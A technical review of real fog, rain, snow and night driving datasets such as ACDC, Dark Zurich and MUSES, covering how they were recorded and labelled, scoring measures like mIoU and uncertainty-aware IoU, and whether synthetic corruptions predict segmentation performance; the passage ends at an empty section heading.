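# Real driving datasets of fog, rain, snow and night, and whether synthetic corruptions predict performance on them

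## What fog, rain, snow and darkness do to driving perception, and how it is scored

Driving perception is the part of an automated car that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, including where the lane runs, what is in it and how far away those objects are. Cameras supply most of the detail. Many test vehicles add lidar, which times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. Neural networks interpret both kinds of data. They learn from hand-labelled recordings, most of which show dry streets in daylight.

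*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), which introduced one of the main bad-weather datasets, defines normal conditions as daytime and clear weather, with no precipitation and no snow on the ground. Adverse conditions here are fog, rain, snow and night. The real recordings of them come mainly from ACDC, Dark Zurich, Seeing Through Fog, the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset and the weather-tagged parts of BDD100K.

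Most tests use either semantic segmentation or object detection. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. In object detection, it draws a rectangular box around each object of certain classes and names the class. Segmentation suits surfaces like road and pavement, which a box can't outline well, while detection makes it possible to count individual cars and people.

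### What reaches the camera

Fog fades colours and flattens contrast, and it does so by distance. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, work from the standard optical model of fog, which in its common notation reads:

I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

I is the colour the camera records at pixel x, J is the colour it would record in clear air, and A is the atmospheric light, roughly the pale grey of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the lens. It decreases with distance d at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

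Meteorological visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 0.05. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/β. Fog by definition has a visibility under 1 km, so its β is at least 0.003 per metre.

In a thick fog with a visibility of 50 m, β is 3/50, or 0.06 per metre. The transmission at 30 m is then exp(−1.8), about 0.17, so only 17 percent of the light from a car 30 m ahead arrives, and atmospheric light replaces the rest. If the car and a wall just behind it differ by 100 steps of brightness in clear air, they differ by 17 in this fog. At 10 m they would differ by 55.

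The model assumes that the fog is uniform and that A is the same across the whole image. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because lamps light the fog unevenly at night.

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, separate raindrops by how large they appear in the picture. Near drops leave visible streaks, while far drops cover less than a pixel each and blend into a haze that follows much the same law as fog. For the camera of KITTI, an older driving dataset from Karlsruhe, they calculated that only 1.24 percent of drops cover a pixel or more in rain of 50 mm an hour, so nearly all the falling water acts as haze. The haze is thin, though, since their attenuation formula, with distance in kilometres, leaves about 88 percent of the light at 30 m in that downpour.

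When it rains, the road turns glossy and mirrors lights and cars, the sky darkens, and water collects on the glass. Much of what makes a rainy street hard to read comes from these effects rather than from the rain in the air. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of weather effects on car sensors, warns that a single drop on the lens can disable a camera of any resolution.

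Falling snow makes the brightness of the image fluctuate and breaks up the outlines of objects. Flakes that land on the lens melt to slush and may refreeze into an opaque patch. Snow on the ground covers lane lines and road markings, even after the sky clears.

In the dark, less light reaches the camera sensor, and the image is grainy, partly because photons arrive at random and partly because the sensor's electronics add noise. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) simulates low light by lowering pixel values and adding both kinds of noise. Headlamps and lit signs add glare, and no single exposure suits both a lamp and the unlit pavement beside it.

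### What comes back to the lidar

Lidar emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but particles in the air do. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* that these particles scatter a laser pulse back or aside, so the sensor registers a return too early or not at all. An early return adds a point where there is only air, and a missing one leaves a gap where there may be a pedestrian.

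In fog, false lidar points gather close to the car. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes how they form a doughnut-shaped ring around the sensor when fog envelops it. Many lidars can report either the strongest echo of each pulse or the last one. The last echo usually contains fewer false points, since light that gets through the fog to a solid object returns later than light from the droplets, but *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) shows a significant number of false points even there. Fog can also severely reduce lidar's range. Zhang and colleagues report a weather-chamber test at a visibility of 17 m in which lidar detected a human target only at 13 m, with very few points on it. In lighter fog, with a visibility of 162 m, the detection range was 47 m.

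Falling snow also produces noise points, which lay mainly within 10 m of the sensor in measurements cited by the review *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022). Snow that a leading car whirls up is worse. In Nordic road tests that Zhang and colleagues describe, it left voids in the point cloud both ahead of the test car and behind it. Rain reduces the number of points from the ground, because puddles deflect the pulses and few return. However, Dreissig and colleagues caution that a higher rain rate does not always give a worse point cloud.

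### Cityscapes and the scores

Cityscapes is the usual clear-weather training set for street scenes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they judged that such weather needs its own datasets. Annotators traced 5,000 images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half per image. Of these images, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The benchmark scores 19 classes.

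Its main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their union. In pixels:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP those it wrongly assigns to it, and FN those it misses. Suppose 100 pixels show a car, and the model labels 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly. TP is 80, FP is 10, FN is 20, and the IoU is 80/110, or 73 percent. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU over the classes. If the IoU is 95 percent for road, 73 percent for car and 30 percent for bicycle, the mIoU is 66 percent.

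mIoU weights every class equally, so the rare bicycle class counts as much as the road. Within a class, large objects dominate the score because each pixel counts once over the whole test set, as Cordts and colleagues point out. Fog hides distant objects first, and these cover few pixels, so a model can miss every distant pedestrian with only a modest drop in mIoU.

Cordts and colleagues tested a predictor that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent label, roughly road at the bottom and sky at the top. It scored about 10 percent, which is effectively the bottom of the scale. They also found that a model did 3.8 points better on test images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and they suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. Differences of a few points can therefore arise without bad weather.

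Detection needs another measure, since a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence. A box counts as a hit if its IoU with a labelled box reaches a threshold, often 50 percent. Average precision (AP) is computed by going down the list from the most confident box, and it is higher when the detector finds many objects with few false alarms along the way. Suppose a test set has four cars and the detector returns four boxes. In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are hits and the third is a false alarm. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are hits, is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 at the three hits. The car the detector missed contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69 percent. The mean of AP over classes is mAP. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision values.

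An AP score always needs to be reported with its overlap threshold. AP50 counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The COCO benchmark of everyday photographs popularized a stricter version, which averages AP over thresholds from 50 to 95 percent and gives much lower scores for the same detector.

A fall in any of these scores can be expressed as an absolute drop, which is the difference in points, or a relative drop, which is that difference divided by the clear-weather score. Falls from 80 to 60 and from 40 to 20 are both absolute drops of 20 points, but the relative drops are 25 and 50 percent.

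How robust a model looks can depend on whether its drop in performance is measured in absolute or relative terms. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested the common detector Faster R-CNN on artificially degraded COCO images, with smaller and larger versions of the network that extracts its image features. The smallest version fell from 36.3 to 18.2 AP and the largest from 41.3 to 23.4. Both lost about 18 points, but the relative drop was 50 percent for the smallest and 43 percent for the largest. The largest version therefore looks more robust by the relative measure, while by the absolute measure it is just about 5 points better on both clean and degraded images.

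### Synthetic corruptions

Degraded images of that kind need no new labels, because each corrupted image keeps the labels of the clean one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard method in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They defined 15 image corruptions in four groups and applied them to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for object recognition.

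| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted pane, a fast-moving camera, a rapid approach |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice crystals on the lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
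| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, local stretching, an enlarged low-resolution image, compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 degraded versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant them only for testing, because a model's score on corruptions it has trained on doesn't measure how well it handles unexpected ones.

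Michaelis and colleagues adapted the code to images of any size and applied it to three detection datasets. Their Cityscapes-C applies all 15 corruptions at five severities to the Cityscapes validation set, and its main score is the average over the 75 combinations. Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 AP on the clean images and 12.2 on Cityscapes-C, a drop of about two thirds. On COCO, a detector of the same type with nearly the same clean score lost only half of it under corruption, and they note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

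The set is an incomplete stand-in for weather because its 15 corruptions include no rain or night corruption. Brightness and the noise corruptions are the closest to night. Eleven of the 15 are outside the weather group, so the average mostly reflects noise, blur and digital artefacts. The severity levels also have no physical unit. Level 3 fog does not correspond to a particular visibility in metres, whereas a value of β in the optical model does.

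The fog corruption differs from real fog more fundamentally because it ignores scene depth. Hendrycks and Dietterich render it with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures, and lay the result over the image. A bumper 5 m away and a building 100 m away get the same kind of haze. Kar and colleagues object that such uniform effects are unlikely to occur in the real world. Their version applies the fog equation to a depth map, so the fog thickens with distance.

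How bad a corrupted image looks is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. Michaelis and colleagues compared the size of the pixel changes with the share of its score that a detector kept. Unexpectedly, the detector tended to keep more of its score under larger changes, though the correlation was weak (0.45). Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure alone, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels and has a drastic effect. So how convincing a synthetic fog looks to a person may not indicate whether it tests the right weakness in a network, and only scores on real images can settle that.

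Real datasets can show how much worse a model trained in clear weather performs in actual fog, rain, snow and darkness. They can also show whether its scores on synthetic corruptions predict that performance, at least well enough to rank one model above another. Michaelis and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their synthetic benchmark was a useful approximation for natural weather, but their comparison with real driving images used only three training variants of a single detector. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) later tested many segmentation models in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using ACDC for the real conditions.

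## How Dark Zurich and ACDC were recorded and labelled

To score a model on real fog or darkness, researchers need to know what every pixel shows. They rely on people to label the same degraded images the model sees. If darkness hides a cyclist, the annotator has to guess or leave the area blank. A wrong guess becomes an error in the reference labels. A blank area is left out of the score, so the model isn't penalized for failing where the darkness did the most damage. Synthetic corruptions avoid this problem because their labels come from the clean image.

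An invalid region is a part of an image whose content a person can't identify from that image alone. The ETH Zurich group that created Dark Zurich and ACDC also photographed the same places in clear daylight and showed the annotators both pictures, so that they could label many of these regions.

### Small sets from fog and night

The group labelled its first bad-weather sets without such help. Sakaridis and colleagues published Foggy Driving in 2017 alongside their synthetic fog. They took 51 of its 101 images with a phone around Zurich and found the other 50 on the web. They labelled 33 images finely and 68 only coarsely. The finely labelled images contain an average of 7.2 labelled people and 8.7 labelled vehicles, fairly close to Cityscapes, while the coarsely labelled ones contain 0.8 people and 3.3 vehicles. Some of those roads may have been emptier, but the coarse labels are also incomplete.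 The team therefore left these images out of its detection tests, where a car that the annotator had missed would count as a false alarm if a detector found it.

According to *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018), most images in Foggy Driving show relatively light fog, and most of those with dense fog have only coarse labels. The same paper introduced Foggy Zurich, a collection of 3,808 foggy images with a small, finely labelled test set in dense fog. The test set has 40 images in the longer journal version, *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019). That version attributes the shortage of foggy data to the rarity of fog and the difficulty of labelling it.

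In *Dark Model Adaptation*, Dai and Van Gool (2018) compiled 35,000 driving images ranging from daytime through twilight to darkness, and labelled 50 of the night images.

Test sets of this size make mIoU unstable. If a bus appears in only one of 40 images, that bus decides one of the 19 class scores in the average. For Foggy Driving, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore also reported an average over the ten classes with plenty of examples.

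### Dark Zurich

Dark Zurich was the group's first dataset to use daytime images to help with labelling. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) describes how the team drove several laps in separate parts of Zurich, repeating each lap on the same day in daylight, then at twilight and then in the dark. A GoPro Hero 5, a consumer action camera, filmed from the top of the front windshield, and a GPS receiver logged the position. The team paired each dark image with the daytime image that had the nearest GPS position.

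Dark Zurich contains 8,779 images. Most are unlabelled and are used to train methods that adapt a daytime model first to twilight and then to night. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) introduced 151 labelled night images, and the 2020 paper added 50 more, for a total of 201. BDD100K already had 345 labelled night images, but the Zurich team judged those labels unreliable.

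Labelling took two steps. The annotator first saw only the night image and marked the areas that she could assign with certainty to one of the 19 classes or to none of them. Everything else became the invalid mask, a map with the value 1 at invalid pixels and 0 at valid ones. She then received the daytime image and drew the class labels, including those for dark areas that she could now identify. Those areas stayed invalid in the mask, so a dark building front could be labelled as a building and also marked as unidentifiable from the night image alone.

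Because the two cameras were never in exactly the same position, the annotators drew the borders of such areas cautiously and left a blank strip where an edge was uncertain. They left areas unlabelled if they couldn't identify them even with the daytime picture, and these areas were not scored. The method works best for things that don't move, because a daytime picture can show that a black patch is a wall but not whether a pedestrian was standing in front of it that night.

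### How the ACDC team recorded and matched its images

The correspondences in ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, are pairs of images of the same place. The team extended Dark Zurich's approach from night to fog, rain and snow. They filmed on Swiss roads, again with a GoPro, covering only one adverse condition in each recording, and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They then drove the same routes again in clear daytime weather.

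Matching images from the two drives by nearest GPS position can fail where the route loops. The car passes the same junction twice, perhaps facing a different street each time, and a GPS error of a few metres can pair an image with one from the wrong pass. The ACDC team prevents this by using the fact that both drives follow the route in the same direction. Each image in the bad-weather drive must match either the same point in the clear drive as the previous image did or a later one.

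Dynamic programming finds the best matching under this rule. It builds up the solution from shorter pieces of the route. Let d(i, j) be the distance between position i of the bad-weather drive and position j of the clear drive. The lowest total distance for matching the first i positions, with position i matched to j, is:

C(1, j) = d(1, j)

C(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest C(i − 1, k) with k ≤ j

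The algorithm fills in this table, takes the smallest value in the last row and traces back the choices that led to it.

Suppose a car passes a junction, drives 100 m away and returns, so that each drive has three positions. GPS error puts the third foggy position 2 m from the first clear position and 4 m from the third. Nearest-neighbour matching would match it to the first, which is from the wrong pass. Under the order rule, the third foggy position could match the first clear position only if the second foggy position did too, which would add about 100 m to the total distance between matched positions. Matching it to the third clear position adds only 4 m, so the algorithm makes that match.

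ACDC contains 4,006 images taken in adverse conditions, with 1,000 each for fog, rain and snow and 1,006 for night. Each has a matched image taken in normal conditions. The team split the adverse-condition images by location into 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, so that a model can't score well by memorizing streets. The team keeps the test labels private, so researchers upload their predictions to a server for scoring.

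### Two stages of labelling

ACDC's annotators also worked in two stages. In the first, they labelled what they could identify in the adverse image and left ambiguous areas without a class. In the second, they consulted the matched normal-condition image and the original adverse video. The normal-condition image can't show the moving objects in the adverse scene, but the video helps identify them because a car that is blurred in one frame may be recognizable in a neighbouring one.

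Annotators had up to 20 minutes per image in the second stage, not counting quality control. They were asked to spend the time on other road users first, and on distant or unclear objects that the weather had affected most. Labelling a whole image took 3.3 hours on average, about twice as long as fine labelling of a Cityscapes image.

The first stage of labelling covered about 85 percent of all pixels. The second covered another 7.5 percent, leaving 7.5 percent unlabelled. For most classes, more than 5 percent of the labelled pixels lie in invalid regions.

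Ordinary mIoU on ACDC covers every pixel labelled with a class, including the roughly one in twelve that people could not identify from the image alone. A model can still get many of these right from context, since there is usually road in front of the car and sky above the roofs. But the score still overstates performance in one respect, because it excludes the pixels that annotators could not identify even with a clear picture and a video.

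### Scoring a model that can abstain

A car may be safer if its vision system reports that it can't identify an area than if it guesses, but ordinary IoU doesn't reward this. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore introduced uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU) with Dark Zurich, and ACDC also uses it. UIoU lets the model mark pixels as invalid and adds two counts to the three in ordinary IoU. Both count pixels of the class that the model marks as invalid. True invalids (TI) are also invalid in the mask, while false invalids (FI) are pixels that a person could identify.

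UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

If the model never abstains, TI and FI are zero and the formula is ordinary IoU.

Suppose 100 pixels of a night image show pavement. A street lamp lights 70 of them, and the other 30 are too dark to identify without the daytime picture. A model that never abstains labels 65 lit pixels and 10 dark ones as pavement and the remaining 25 as road. It also labels 10 road pixels as pavement. Its IoU is 75/(75 + 10 + 25), or 68 percent.

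Now the model marks its least certain pixels as invalid. These are 25 of the dark pixels, including the 20 it had wrong, and 5 lit pixels it had right. TP is 65, TI is 25, FI is 5, FN is 5 and FP is still 10. UIoU is 90/110, or 82 percent. A model that marked the whole image as invalid would get 30 percent, since the 70 lit pixels would all be false invalids.

Abstaining on a pixel that people can identify lowers the true class's score as much as predicting the wrong class does. But a wrong prediction lowers the overall average more, because it also counts as a false positive for the predicted class.

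Most segmentation networks have no separate way to abstain, but they produce a softmax probability for each class at each pixel. The highest of these probabilities can serve as the model's confidence, and pixels below a chosen threshold are treated as invalid. Sakaridis and colleagues proved that some threshold gives a class a UIoU above its plain IoU if confidence is lower on every invalid pixel than on every valid one and the model makes at least one mistake for that class in an invalid region. When confidence doesn't separate invalid from valid pixels this cleanly, abstaining may raise or lower the score.

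The ACDC team tested how real networks do. To avoid picking one threshold, it computed UIoU at many thresholds between 0 and 1 and averaged the results. RefineNet, a segmentation network that the team trained on ACDC itself, scored as follows with three sources of confidence:

| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, never abstains | 63.6 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
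| Softmax | 60.6 | 51.4 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| True invalid mask | 67.9 | 61.1 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 68.8 |

The columns for single conditions come from networks trained on that condition alone, and the last column from a network trained on all four.

Softmax confidence is evidently a poor guide to what people can and can't see. RefineNet scored 62.5 with its own softmax confidence and 65.3 with no abstention, while DeepLabv3+, a stronger network, scored 67.8 and 70.0. Another network, trained to predict the invalid masks, also scored lower with its learned confidence (52.0) than with a constant one (53.0).

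The last row assumes the network identifies the invalid regions perfectly. Every labelled pixel in them counts as correct, so all remaining errors lie in areas that people could identify. The score rises by only 3.5 points, to 68.8. At night it rises by 8.9 points but is still 39 points short of perfect. Most of RefineNet's errors on ACDC are therefore failures to recognize things that a person can see in the same picture.

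### Limits of the recordings

The team mounted the camera outside the windshield at night and in normal conditions, and behind it in fog, rain and snow, which kept the camera dry. A rainy image therefore differs from its clear match because of the windshield, including any reflections and drops on it, as well as the rain. Night images don't have this problem, so comparing them with normal images isolates the effect of the condition better than comparing rain or snow images does.

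The choice of Switzerland was partly deliberate. The ACDC paper argues that Swiss roads resemble those in Cityscapes, which was also recorded in central Europe, so testing a model from one dataset on the other isolates the effect of visual conditions. The argument is fair as far as location goes, but the cameras also differ, so the GoPro's images as well as the weather can affect how a model trained on Cityscapes performs. It is also unclear how far results from Switzerland apply to, say, a North American highway in a snowstorm.

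ACDC includes only stretches where conditions were intense, so its fog score measures performance in heavy fog and probably overstates how much performance drops on a typical foggy drive. This matters less for ranking models than for estimating how often a car would fail. Because each recording covers only one condition, ACDC also excludes rain or snow at night, when wet roads and headlamp glare occur together.

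### The extended ACDC and MUSES

An extended version of ACDC also counts the matched normal-condition images, for a total of 8,012. All 4,006 adverse-condition images now have panoptic labels, which give every pixel a class and separate individual objects, such as two cars parked side by side. Researchers can derive bounding boxes from these labels, so ACDC now supports object detection as well as segmentation.

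The extension also labels 1,503 of the normal-condition images, bringing the total to 5,509. Researchers can therefore run the same model on clear and adverse images from the same camera and roads, and attribute more of the difference in performance to the conditions than in tests that start from Cityscapes. The windshield still complicates the comparison for fog, rain and snow, and parked cars and foliage may differ between the drives.

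Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues recorded *MUSES*, a successor from the same laboratory, in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023 and labelled 2,500 images with the 19 Cityscapes classes. Of these, 500 show clear weather by day, 1,000 show fog, rain or snow by day, and 1,000 show night scenes, divided equally among clear weather, fog, rain and snow. MUSES therefore covers the combinations of night with fog, rain or snow that ACDC leaves out. The team again repeated each adverse route in clear daylight, separated the splits by location and withheld the test labels.

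The car carried an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames and works well in scenes with strong contrasts. Both cameras sat in a waterproof box behind an acrylic window, which the team coated to repel water and wiped regularly.

In the second stage of labelling, the annotators could consult brightened versions of the image, the lidar and event data, neighbouring frames and the clear-weather drive. They averaged 4.6 hours per image and spent half of that on the second stage, compared with 20 minutes for the same stage in ACDC. Even so, only 78.5 percent of the pixels received a valid label, compared with 92.5 percent in ACDC. The larger share of night scenes is a likely reason, since fog and darkness were the hardest conditions to label.

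MUSES also provides a direct measure of how much labels made from the image alone inflate a model's score. Brödermann and colleagues scored one trained network against the labels from each stage using panoptic quality, which combines how many objects a model finds with how well it outlines them. The network scored 58.0 against the first-stage labels and 46.9 against the final ones. The network and images were the same both times, so the 11-point fall came entirely from the fuller labels, which contain about one and a half times as many objects.

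The team labelled camera images rather than lidar points because the lidar often missed objects. In fog, 22 percent of the labelled objects had no lidar returns and 43 percent had fewer than ten. Combining the camera with the other three sensors still raised a network's panoptic quality from 46.9 to 53.6. The gain was 10.3 points at night and 4.7 by day, but only 3.8 in fog.

Brödermann and colleagues also trained the same segmentation network on ACDC and on MUSES, then tested each version on both datasets. On MUSES, the ACDC-trained version scored 66.9 mIoU, 10.2 points below the MUSES-trained one. On ACDC, the MUSES-trained version scored 72.0, only 4.3 points below the ACDC-trained one, although MUSES has slightly fewer training images. The team suspects that MUSES's more varied scenes and better labels explain the smaller gap. MUSES contains all four of ACDC's conditions, so the 4.3-point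 gap probably comes more from the change of camera, roads and labelling than from unfamiliar weather. Training a model on Cityscapes and testing it on ACDC involves a similar change of dataset, in addition to the fog, rain, snow or darkness.

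## Segmentation models trained in clear weather and tested on real adverse images

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues took five networks trained only on Cityscapes street scenes and tested them without adaptation on the 2,000 ACDC test images. Networks that did well on Cityscapes did badly on ACDC. HRNet, then a very recent design that processes the image at high resolution throughout to keep fine outlines, scored 80.4 mIoU on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, a drop of 45.1 points, or 56 percent.

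| Network trained on Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DANet | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |

The last column is the score on all the test images together, so it isn't the average of the other four. Every network did best in rain and worst at night. HRNet's 20.6 at night is only about 10 points above the Cityscapes score of a predictor that ignores the image.

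DeepLabv2, an older network, beat HRNet on ACDC despite having a lower clear-weather score, which was only 65.1 on the Cityscapes validation set according to the supplement by Sakaridis and colleagues. Choosing between the two by their clear-weather scores would therefore have meant picking the worse one for bad weather.

### What labelled adverse images restore

The ACDC team trained four networks on ACDC's own 1,600 training images. On the test images, HRNet scored 75.0, DeepLabv3+ 70.0, RefineNet 65.3 and DeepLabv2 55.3. This moved HRNet from last place to first.

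HRNet's 45.1-point drop therefore has two parts. Training on ACDC instead of Cityscapes raises its score on the ACDC test images by 39.7 points. This part of the drop measures unfamiliarity, since the network could use the information in the images once it had trained on similar ones. The other 5.4 points are the difference between the Cityscapes-trained network's score on Cityscapes and the ACDC-trained network's score on ACDC. They measure the difficulty that remains after training, from objects that are too dark, too faint or too far away.

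The 5.4 points are a rough figure because the two test sets show different streets, ACDC has about half as many training images as Cityscapes, and ACDC's labels include regions that people could identify only with help. The split also depends on the network. DeepLabv2's score dropped by 27.1 points, of which 17.3 were due to unfamiliarity and 9.8 remained after training.

A small amount of labelled data recovers much of the accuracy lost by training only in clear weather. DeepLabv2 scored 47.1 after training with 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. The first 100 images brought more than half of the total gain over the Cityscapes-trained version. Labelling them takes about 330 hours, at 3.3 hours per image.

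Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet did so badly because it had enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes, learning details that don't hold in other datasets. To test this, they trained one HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, slightly better than the Cityscapes-only network, and 74.8 on ACDC, level with the ACDC-only network. So a network can work in bad weather without losing accuracy in clear weather. The result fits the overfitting explanation, but it doesn't show why HRNet fell so far below RefineNet when both were trained only on Cityscapes.

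HRNet also scored higher when trained on all four conditions together than when trained on each one separately: 74.7 versus 70.8 in fog, 65.3 versus 63.2 at night, 77.7 versus 72.7 in rain and 76.3 versus 70.2 in snow. The combined training set had four times as many images, so the gains could come from the variety of images, the number of them, or both. DeepLabv3+ improved by less than 2 points in fog, at night and in rain, and its snow score fell slightly.

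### Which objects trained networks still miss

The ACDC team examined the remaining difficulty class by class, using four DeepLabv3+ networks that each trained and tested on one condition. The team calls them condition experts. These are some of their IoU scores:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Pavement | 77.4 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
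| Sky | 98.2 | 84.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Traffic sign | 71.7 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Person | 53.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Bicycle | 40.1 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| Truck | 69.3 | 8.3 | 67.7 | 61.7 |

Road and pavement both have their lowest scores in snow. The team attributes this to snow cover, which makes the two surfaces look alike. Pavement's score falls much more, probably because pavement covers fewer pixels, so the same misclassified area is a larger share of it.

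At night, scores fall for things that no lamp lights. Sky, traffic signs, buildings and vegetation all have their lowest scores at night, with sky falling to 84.2 and traffic signs to 54.4. Road has its highest score at night, perhaps because headlamps light it.

The scores for people, riders and bicycles are all lowest in fog, and the team suspects that low contrast and the small size of distant objects combine to hide them. The fog expert's overall score of 68.7 understates this safety problem. That score is 9.5 points above the night expert's, but the fog expert is 14 points worse at finding the pixels of people.

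The truck score of 8.3 at night is an outlier. If the night expert had scored 65 on trucks, roughly what the others did, its average would have been about 3 points higher. The low score may be due to a small number of trucks in the night images.

Models trained only in clear weather miss large surfaces as well as faint or distant objects. RefineNet trained on Cityscapes scored 66.3 on road and 28.9 on pavement across ACDC, compared with 92.5 and 71.2 after training on ACDC. Its score for cars started higher, at 72.6, and rose to 85.8. DeepLabv2 scored 44.2 on sky when trained on Cityscapes and 92.5 when trained on ACDC.

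### Training on one condition and testing on another

The team also tested each DeepLabv3+ expert on the conditions it had not been trained on. In the table below, each row is a test condition and each column is a training set.

| Tested on | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
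| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Every expert beat the Cityscapes-trained network in every condition. Transfer between fog, rain and snow was roughly symmetric. For example, the fog expert scored 59.1 in snow, and the snow expert scored 59.2 in fog.

The night expert averaged 54.6 in fog, rain and snow, while the experts for those three conditions averaged 41.6 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that networks generalize better from night to other conditions than from those conditions to night.

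That inference is weaker than it looks, because night images are hard for every network, including the one trained on them. It is fairer to compare each network with the expert for the condition being tested. The night expert scored below the expert for that condition by 10.2 points in fog, 17.9 in rain and 20.9 in snow, an average of 16.3. At night, the fog, rain and snow experts scored below the night expert by 18.5, 13.2 and 21.2 points, an average of 17.6. The two averages differ by only 1.3 points, so this comparison shows almost no asymmetry.

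In each daytime condition, the night expert was also the weakest of the three experts not trained on that condition. The rain expert was the strongest of the three in every condition other than rain, including night. Based on these results, a team that could label only one kind of bad weather would do best to choose rain.

### Adapting with unlabelled images

Labelling adverse images takes more work than recording them, so many methods train on labelled Cityscapes images together with unlabelled adverse ones. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Its scores aren't comparable with those of models trained only on clear-weather images, because the network has already trained on the kind of image used in the test.

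Adaptation helped surprisingly little when the ACDC team tried eight methods on DeepLabv2 in 2021. The model scored 38.0 without adaptation, and six of the methods lowered its score. CLAN raised it by one point. FDA, which changes the Fourier spectrum of the training images to resemble that of the target images, raised it to 45.7, still below the 47.1 that DeepLabv2 achieved with 100 labelled images.

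These methods had brought large gains on the usual test of the time, adapting from rendered images, including video-game scenes, to Cityscapes, but those gains did not carry over to real weather. Adapting to one condition at a time worked somewhat better, although in snow only FDA beat the unadapted network.

Methods that used more than unlabelled images did better. MGCDA, the map-guided method from the second Dark Zurich paper, also uses the matched normal-condition images, and it raised RefineNet from 43.7 to 48.7. GCMA, published with the first Dark Zurich labels, was adapted from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich and scored 53.4 on ACDC without training on any ACDC images. DANNet, also adapted to Dark Zurich, scored 47.6 on ACDC's night images, where networks trained only on clear weather scored 20 to 30.

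Even GCMA scored below the 55.3 that the old DeepLabv2 reached when trained on ACDC labels. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that labelled adverse images helped more than a better architecture trained only on normal conditions. That conclusion was fair for the networks available in 2021, but results from later ones have overturned it.

*ICM* (2026), an adaptation method, trains on labelled Cityscapes images and the 1,600 ACDC training images without their labels. Its ablation studies and parameter tuning use the labelled ACDC validation images, so labels from bad-weather images still influence the final method even though the network never trains on them.

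### Newer architectures and their confidence

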